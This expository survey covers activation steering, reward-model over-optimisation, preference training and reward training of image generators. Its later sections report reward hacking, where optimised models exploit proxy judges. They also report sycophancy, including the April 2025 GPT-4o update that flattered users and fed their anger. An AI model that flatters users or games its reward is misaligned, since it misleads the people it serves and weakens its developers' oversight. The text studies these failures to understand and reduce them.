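Suppose that a model is completing "Today I feel" and has four possible next words. Let M be −1 for "tired", 0 for "fine", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic". Steering towards joy gives these probabilities:

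| Strength α | tired | fine | happy | ecstatic | Joyful words together | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 5.52 |

Raising α makes a word more probable as long as its M is above the steered model's average M. That average rises with α and passes the M of one word after another, so the probability of "fine" peaks near α = 0.75 and that of "happy" near 1.9, while that of "ecstatic" keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except for tokens with the highest or lowest M. In this model, tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it, and the concept's total probability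 rises throughout, along an S-shaped curve. In the example, raising α from 2 to 4 mostly shifts probability from some joyful words to others, and the model's output becomes less varied.

Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability, in nats, that the model assigns to the next token in ordinary text. At small steering strengths α, it rises by about ½α² times the variance of M, so doubling the strength quadruples the increase. There is no term proportional to α because the unsteered model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy. Like the perception cost of image guidance, the increase measures how much the model has changed, whether for better or worse. A model steered to be more joyful should predict ordinary text less well even if its own writing is excellent, so the increase does not by itself show that steering necessarily harms overall performance, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues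 conclude it does.

Real transformers rescale their activations before computing the logits. When α is very large, αv is much larger than the rest of the activation, so only the direction of v remains after rescaling. The output then no longer depends on the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off instead of rising indefinitely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found both the early rise and the plateau in eleven models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters. With the vector for mathematics at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean". Most of the concept curves were S-shaped, and the exceptions arose partly because punctuation sometimes became the most likely token.

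### Activations the model can't decode

The simplified model can turn any activation into sensible probabilities, but a real model may not. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that normal activations lie on or near a thin surface, or manifold, within a much larger space. Later layers have learned to process activations near this surface, and their output becomes less reliable farther away. A steering vector moves activations in a straight line, so a large enough strength takes them off the surface. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation it changes, or longer, to have the desired effect.

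Weak steering may fail for the opposite reason. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that later layers moved slightly disturbed activations back towards natural ones. It proposes that steering works when it moves an activation into a different basin, a region where later layers move activations towards a different natural state. Both accounts fit the general pattern, but neither predicts the strength at which a particular model will fail.

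### The trade-off between trait and text quality

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, with strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for trait expression, coherence and relevance to the question. As strength increased, trait expression rose to a peak and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, so they don't show how good the text is at the best strength for each behaviour.

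The fall in trait expression that Bas and Novak found may differ from the S-shaped curves of Taimeskhanov and colleagues because the two studies gave their judges different instructions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told the judge to count any word linked to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense, while Bas and Novak asked how well the whole response showed the trait. A string of happy words would pass the first test but probably do badly on the second.

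Steering worked best on general dispositions. For personality traits such as extraversion, it scored 90.8 on trait expression, slightly above the 87.9 the same model scored with a prompt. For public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored only 51.4, against 89.1 with a prompt. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's manner but can't supply the facts needed to impersonate someone. Steering was less predictable on format, producing double spacing well but often doing worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

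The distance between the positive and negative examples didn't predict which behaviours could be steered well (correlation −0.05). Using more examples improved steering. For a vegan persona, vectors made from larger sets kept improving as the steering strength rose beyond the point where vectors from small sets peaked.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. The models had to write about 60 everyday concepts, such as carrots and socks, in response to neutral requests such as "Tell a story". The four models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and each came in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

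Prompting and fine-tuning added the concept more reliably than steering and kept the text more fluent. This agrees with results from AxBench, an earlier benchmark covering thousands of concepts. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that simple prompting beat the steering methods tested on AxBench, and that stronger steering added more of the concept but steadily reduced fluency and instruction following. In the base models Macocco and colleagues tested, successful steering often produced repetition. One model steered towards carrots repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". The more strongly a concept appeared, the more similar the different texts became, which is a mild form of mode collapse.

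Prompting did worse when the task was to remove something from the model's output. On inputs designed to draw out rude or abusive language, all three steering methods reduced such language more than prompting or fine-tuning did. This was the only removal task, and Macocco and colleagues note that more elaborate prompts might do better.

Prompting can also fail to add a property. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) tried to make models ask one of seven types of question about a topic, such as questions about its causes, its scope or the alternatives. Gemma-2-9B asked about scope only 26% of the time when prompted to, but 93% of the time when steered, and the questions were almost equally well formed. Prompting worked better for questions about criteria, succeeding 98% of the time against 80% for steering.

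Macocco and colleagues also found that steering barely affected the instruction-tuned models, which still followed the request and ignored the added concept. But Morise successfully steered two instruction-tuned models, so this doesn't hold for all of them. The results may differ because of the methods, steering strengths or concepts used, and neither study separates these effects.

### Collapses that standard tests miss

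Researchers often use perplexity to check steered text. Perplexity is low when the text is predictable to a language model. Macocco and colleagues found zero correlation between perplexity and fluency across 48 combinations of model and method. They used fluency ratings from a judge model, which broadly agreed with people's ratings on 1,200 samples. Endless repetition has low perplexity because it is predictable, while vivid writing can have high perplexity. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. It worked well because repetition was the main fault in these texts, and it might miss subtler damage.

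Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found that other common tests also miss the loss of coherence. They steered two instruction-tuned models towards and away from six personas, including a humorous one, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge coherence. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that doesn't require writing paragraphs, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at steering strengths where the text had become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell only at greater strengths than those at which coherence collapsed. Perplexity showed no clear relation to coherence in Qwen2.5-7B, but roughly followed its decline in Llama 3.1-8B.

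Coherence also fell sooner when Izawa and colleagues added a persona than when they removed one. They say this is because the model rarely produces the added style on its own, so steering has to move it farther from its usual text. A steering strength that keeps the text coherent when removing a persona may therefore be too high when adding one.

### Keeping activations near their normal range

Izawa and colleagues reduced the damage by steering only a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens. They did this because adding a vector to the whole residual stream may also amplify unrelated information. In each of the two models, they steered three heads, all in one layer, that accounted for much of the persona's style. To compare methods, they averaged the highest trait scores that each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more. For the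 humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, steering the three heads scored 60.7, against 17.8 for the usual method. Steering the heads came first in 20 of 24 comparisons across both models. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, so the method may be harder to apply there.

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered only a random share of the tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language achieved by steering every token, and steering 70% kept over three quarters of the effect on emotional tone. In a smaller model, perplexity and repetition fell as the share of steered tokens fell. They kept the steering strength constant, so these results don't show whether steering every token more weakly would have worked as well. The best strength also rose as the share fell, which offsets some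 of the benefit of steering fewer tokens.

Another repair is to rotate an activation instead of adding to it, as Jin and colleagues did with image latents. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), simple classifiers could recognise a concept from an activation's direction almost as well as from the whole activation, but its length was almost useless to them. This suggests rotating activations without changing their length. At high steering strengths, however, keeping the length fixed could damage the text, and increasing it modestly lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. Perplexity tracks fluency poorly, so this gain needs to be confirmed with a better measure.

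*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* trains a diffusion model on activations. After steering, the diffusion model partly noises and then denoises the activation, which brings it back towards the activation manifold while keeping much of its meaning. In a base version of Llama 8B, this produced more fluent text that expressed the steered concept equally strongly. *Beyond Steering Vector* replaces the fixed vector with a learned flow that moves the activation in several small steps and can change direction between them.

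Developers can also build the correction into the language model. The design in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) passes activations through layers that keep only the strongest features, so later layers can drop stray components that steering introduces. Its best concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for a standard model, and its fluency fell more slowly as steering strength rose. The method requires a model with the new architecture, so it can't be applied to existing models.

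Morise built the limit into the vector's design. His method uses a sparse autoencoder to measure how often each feature is active in the target type of question and in a reference set of all seven types. It then picks features that bring the model closer to the target and rejects any that would take it too far from the reference set. In tests on Llama 3.1-8B, counting only settings that scored at least 4.5 out of 5 for fluency and format, 85% of the outputs asked for evidence when they should have, compared with 49% for an earlier steering method. For questions about scope, the earlier method did better, with 73% compared with 50%. A tighter limit didn't always preserve fluency better, partly because the limit applies to each new feature rather than to the finished vector.

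### Whether a model can reach the requested output

When expression of a trait peaks and then falls as the strength of a steering vector increases, no strength of that vector can produce more of the trait than the peak. In GenCtrl, Cheng and colleagues show how to estimate which values a model can reach. Their definitions apply to any input a user can adjust, including steering strength, but they tested only prompts.

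They first divide the property into bins. For formality between 0 and 1, they use ten. From one starting conversation, they make many randomly chosen requests and record the bins in which the outputs fall. Suppose that a bin comes up with probability at least p. The chance that m independent samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m, so with N bins the chance of missing any such bin is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, they need

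m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

With N = 10 and both p and δ set to 0.05, 104 samples are required. This number can be calculated without knowing how the model works. In a test on the formality task, 104 samples met the guarantee, and about 40 would have been enough.

The controllable set contains the bins that the model can reach from nearly all starting conversations, here at least 90%. To estimate it, Cheng and colleagues sample many starting conversations and keep only the bins that the model reached from every one. A bin reachable from fewer than 90% of starting conversations has less than a 0.6% chance of being reached from all 50 in a sample of 50.

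The guarantee depends on how the requests are worded and chosen. If a bin is missing, the tested requests probably produce it less than 5% of the time, but a different prompt might produce it easily. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some prompts produced stories at both ends of the formality scale.

Results varied widely even between simple tasks. With worked examples in the prompt, Gemma3-4B could reliably reach 80% of the requested lengths for strings of one to ten characters. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, it covered 61% of the range, while Qwen3-4B covered only 7% and often fell back on stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". But Qwen3-4B was perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request, unlike Gemma3-4B. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number but didn't count as controllable because it failed from too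 many starting points.

Text-to-image models often put an object in the centre when the prompt asked for a corner. A model can also produce every value of a property without giving users control over it. FLUX-s and Stable Diffusion XL produced the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so users would get the saturation they wanted only by chance.

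## Language models optimised against a learned judge

Chatbot developers usually train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which optimises them against a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers. The goal is to produce answers that people would actually prefer. Unlike activation steering, RLHF gives every answer an explicit proxy score, so researchers can plot that score against a second judgement of quality and see where the two diverge.

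### A large reward model in place of people

Such a plot requires quality judgements at many levels of optimisation, which are expensive to collect from people. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers, and they used the gold model's scores to label one answer in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they set aside for testing.

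In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton labelled data with a fixed "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and used the gold model's score as the held-out measure. As optimisation increased, the average gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

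The pattern is much less regular for a single question. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates, a small proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 candidates, it selected a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 candidates, it selected an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. Most people would presumably choose the sponge over the potholes, so the gold model is itself an imperfect judge.

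### How far best-of-n moves a model

Best-of-n has a convenient formula for its KL divergence from the reference model. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

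KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step holds because the average of log u for the best of n answers is −1/n. The formula gives these values:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Square root, d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Once n is large, ten times as many samples add only about 2.3 nats of KL divergence from the original model. Optimising very hard with best-of-n therefore takes a lot of computation, which is one reason developers turn to reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022), OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats on tasks such as summarisation before true quality began to fall.

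Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs. At most, best-of-n can always choose the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the earlier example with an ordinary output, a good one and an exploit, the formula gives 1.89 nats at n = 17, while the true divergence is 1.51.

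The error comes from drawing the same output more than once. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Chatbot answers of several sentences rarely repeat word for word, so the formula should be close for them, but it can be badly wrong for one-word answers.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the gold score well when they used the square root of the KL divergence, d. The gold score R is the gain over the reference model:

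best-of-n: R = d (α − β d);

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β differ between methods and reward models. Broadly, α sets how quickly quality improves at first and β sets how strongly it later declines. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The best amount of optimisation is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, this peak is at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak's d, or four times the peak's KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

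Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000. It then predicted the gold scores well in a new experiment with n up to 60,000. They could not predict the proxy score as well. It rose roughly in proportion to d, but not closely enough for a straight line to predict it.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so a safe KL divergence for one method is a poor guide for the other. Best-of-n chooses among answers that the reference model already writes, whereas each reinforcement learning update starts from the model that the previous update produced. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

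Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline in the gold score to answers that are unlike those in the proxy's training data, because independent Gaussian noise in the proxy would only slow the score's rise. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

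### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. With reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy size and β fell smoothly as size grew, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline. With best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. Developers can use these trends to estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments on smaller ones, at least within the same set-up.

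More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times didn't raise the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially.

The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, partly because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes, which is too few to establish a rule.

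The formulas also suggest that collecting new labels during training would help. If developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score rises by β d log k. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. They ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Whether such a penalty, or an ensemble of reward models, prevents over-optimisation is a separate question.

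The greatest weakness of the experiment is the gold model. Curves based on it show how far a proxy departs from its source of labels, but not how far people's labels can depart from what they want. For example, people may choose an answer that only looks correct.

### Preference training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which comes from rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution:

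r(x) = b log( p*(x) / p_ref(x) ) + b log Z.

The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores, in which b log Z cancels. DPO therefore uses b log(p / p_ref) as the score and trains the language model p to maximise the probability of people's recorded choices. The model contains an implicit reward, much as an image generator contains an implicit classifier.

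Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, even though DPO has no separate judge for the model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven settings of the penalty strength b. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, the 6.9-billion-parameter models were often best after training on only a quarter of the data.

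Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as their formula, so the results don't single out one formula. The smallest model's win rate declined almost immediately. The largest model's showed little or no decline with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers instead of widening it indefinitely.

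The cause may be that very different models can fit the training data equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the dataset compares only the first two, with one person preferring the first and another the second. If the reference model gives these two equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 meet this condition, but so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which put nearly all the probability on an answer that nobody judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, and in a small artificial task all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

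The trained models departed from what people wanted partly in the length of their outputs. This was especially true of the smaller models, whose implicit reward followed length more closely. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't remove the decline in win rate.

### Accurate judges that train worse writers

Choosing the reward model that agrees best with people on a fixed test may not lead to better outputs. Rafailov and colleagues found that, for models of a given size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no clear relation to the quality of the summaries. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar problem with reward models that write their verdicts as text.

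The task was writing stories, where no program can check whether an answer is right. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on pairs of Reddit stories labelled by which story had more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs outside its training data. Its verdicts then served as training labels for smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often.

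Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train writing models. At each step, the writing model produced two new stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and DPO made the chosen story more probable. In seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges trained the writer with the higher peak gold rating, although they were less accurate on the fixed test. Further training also raised one reasoning judge's agreement with the gold model from 79.2% to 82.3% of test pairs, but the later version trained a worse writer than the earlier one.

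The gold ratings again rose and then fell. They used the Elo scale, which comes from chess and turns wins and losses into ratings. In one setting with a reasoning judge, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. On average, writers' ratings fell 130 points from their peak with reasoning judges and 60 with verdict-only judges.

The experiment does not establish that reasoning makes judges easier to exploit. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold model was itself a verdict-only model from the same family, so it might share some biases with the judges that appeared to do better. When a larger model outside the experiment compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

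The stories are another reason to be cautious about the gold rating. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the best writer trained with a verdict-only judge opened with the same line. The gold model compared stories for one prompt at a time, so its ratings could not reflect the repetition across prompts that a person would notice after reading ten of these stories in a row.

### How much optimisation the data can support

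Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but couldn't fit a clean formula to the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the greatest achievable true gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller.

Their model has a large stock of possible answers, whose true values R come independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the true values or the prompt. A steered model uses these comparisons to pick a suitable answer, and its average KL divergence from the reference model is at most K. If Δ is the average true value of its pick minus μ, then

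Δ ≤ σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The proof has two halves. The first uses only the KL budget. The reference model picks without knowing the true values, so the average of exp(t(R − μ)) over its picks is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. A standard inequality states that the average of any quantity f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the second. With f = t(R − μ), this gives

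tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The second half uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, whose expected value remains μ. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the largest R − μ among the suitable answers that appear in the data, or zero if none is above average. Now exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over these answers, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2). The exponential curve bends upwards, so t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(tZ). Hence

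tΔ ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2.

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t completes the proof. Intuitively, the best of N draws from a bell curve is typically about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and M comparisons can't support a choice among more than about 2pM candidates.

Adding data therefore helps very little, because doubling √(log M) requires raising M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

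Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows as log(pM), because a larger budget risks over-optimisation while a smaller one leaves some information in the comparisons unused. With ten times as much data, the budget would rise by about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means roughly ten times as many samples.

The rule is much less precise about the starting budget. Aouad and colleagues prove that a gain of the same form is achievable, but with log(1 + 2pM) replaced by log(p√(2M)), which is only about half as large. If p = 1 and M = 300,000, the data limit lies between 6.7 and 13.3 nats, which for best-of-n means between about 2,100 and 1.6 million samples. The value of p is also unknown for real datasets, so developers still have to find a good budget by experiment. They could then use the rule to adjust it as their data grow.

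The theory also explains why true quality levels off, but not why it then declines. If the proxy gave every answer its expected true value given the comparisons, extra budget would neither raise nor lower true quality. Real reward models can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers, in which case extra budget lowers true quality.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then took 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, optimised against each proxy, and recorded the highest average gold score at any optimisation strength. A straight line in √(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, both for best-of-n and for tilting the pool of answers directly. When they randomised the labels so that about a third changed, it accounted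 for about 95% to 96%.

Lines in M or √M fitted far worse. A line in log M fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that growth is slow and roughly logarithmic, but weaker evidence that it follows the square root of log M.

Every prompt contributed exactly 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to a thousand in the largest. Some of the improvement may come from this variety, and 300,000 comparisons on a few prompts might help much less. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scores to find each peak, so they tested how its height grows with the data, not whether log(pM) predicts the best budget. They didn't test the law with human labels or by actually training a language model.

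### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback from millions of users can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it flatters people and agrees with them too readily. This happened when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

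In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

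Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In small A/B tests, where some users received the new model and others the old one, people seemed to like the new one. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results and released the model.

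By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

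OpenAI's A/B tests were a weak check because they relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. They use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery during training, they will probably do so during the test too. The testers' impressions were closer to a held-out measure, but they were harder to quantify and OpenAI gave them less weight.

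OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed one change at a time, and no curve showing quality at different strengths of optimisation. The incident clearly shows that users' ratings didn't match the intended goal, but not how much of the flattery came from the new signal and how much from optimising too hard.

Sycophancy has remained a problem for other developers too. In May 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison quoted an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

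### How preference training amplifies flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the tilted distribution, the change in the probability of agreement is

Cov( A, exp(r/b) ) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance under the reference model, r is the proxy score, and Z is the average of exp(r/b). Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average of exp(r/b). If optimisation is weak, it is enough to compare average scores. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief also changes little under moderate optimisation, since there are few agreeing answers to amplify.

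Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose a reference model agrees with a user's false belief half the time and corrects it the other half. Every correction scores 1, while nine tenths of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other tenth are charming enough to score 3. Corrections therefore have the higher average score, 1 against 0.3. With weak optimisation, at b = 2, the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 45%, and a developer who tested only this setting would conclude that the reward model discourages flattery. Stronger optimisation raises the share to 52% at b = 1 and 85% at b = 0.5.

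Shapira and colleagues trace the higher scores for agreement to the people who compare answers. In their analysis of an ideal reward model with unlimited data, the difference in scores depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Raters may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They didn't test this conjecture, but it could help explain the GPT-4o update, because ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts.

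To measure how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, researchers took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

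As n grew, best-of-n chose agreeing answers more often on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more honest on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority, and an average over all questions may hide the increase in sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the correction that stops agreement from rising above the reference model's level while changing the optimised model least, as measured by KL divergence. It subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is the larger of zero and b log(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/b) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the example above, the penalty grows as optimisation gets harder, from zero at b = 2 to 0.07 at b = 1 and 0.86 at b = 0.5.

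Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with this correction, although Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The penalty needs a program that detects agreement with a false belief, even when the agreement is only implied. The detector's output would be another proxy score, and a model trained against it could learn to flatter people in ways the detector misses.

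## Image generators trained on preference, object and text-reading scores

Developers also train image generators on rewards. The score may come from a model of people's preferences, an object detector, or a multimodal judge, which is a model that can describe a picture and read any writing in it. Flaws in these scores are often visible in the pictures as lurid colours, repeated faces or extra limbs.

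### Training a denoiser on the finished picture

A diffusion model takes dozens of steps to make a picture, but a reward model needs the finished picture to give a reliable score. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by treating each step as a decision. They called the method denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). At step t, the model has a prompt c and a noisy image x_t, and its action is to draw a slightly cleaner image x_(t−1) from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction. Nobody can calculate the exact probability of the finished picture, but the probability of each small step has a simple formula. The training gradient is the average over many generated pictures of

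r(x_0, c) × [ sum over steps of ∇ log p(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) ],

where r is the reward, x_0 is the finished picture and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters.

Suppose at one step the network predicts 0.20 for some pixel and the sampler draws 0.23. The update moves the prediction towards 0.23 if the finished picture scores above the average for its prompt, and away from 0.23 if it scores below. Most of these small changes are noise, but the useful ones add up over thousands of pictures. DDPO needs only the value of the reward, so the reward can be as simple as the image's file size.

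The other approach passes the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called DRaFT. When the reward model is a neural network, its gradient gives the change to each pixel that would raise the score fastest. The chain rule converts this into changes to the parameters used in the last denoising step, then the step before it, and so on. Over 50 steps the gradients tended to explode, so going back through only the last step worked better. Training this way raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's average score on Human Preference Score v2 (HPS), a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures, from 0.270 to 0.347, compared with 0.303 when going back through all 50 steps. The network uses the same parameters at every step, so training on the last step also changes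 the earlier ones.

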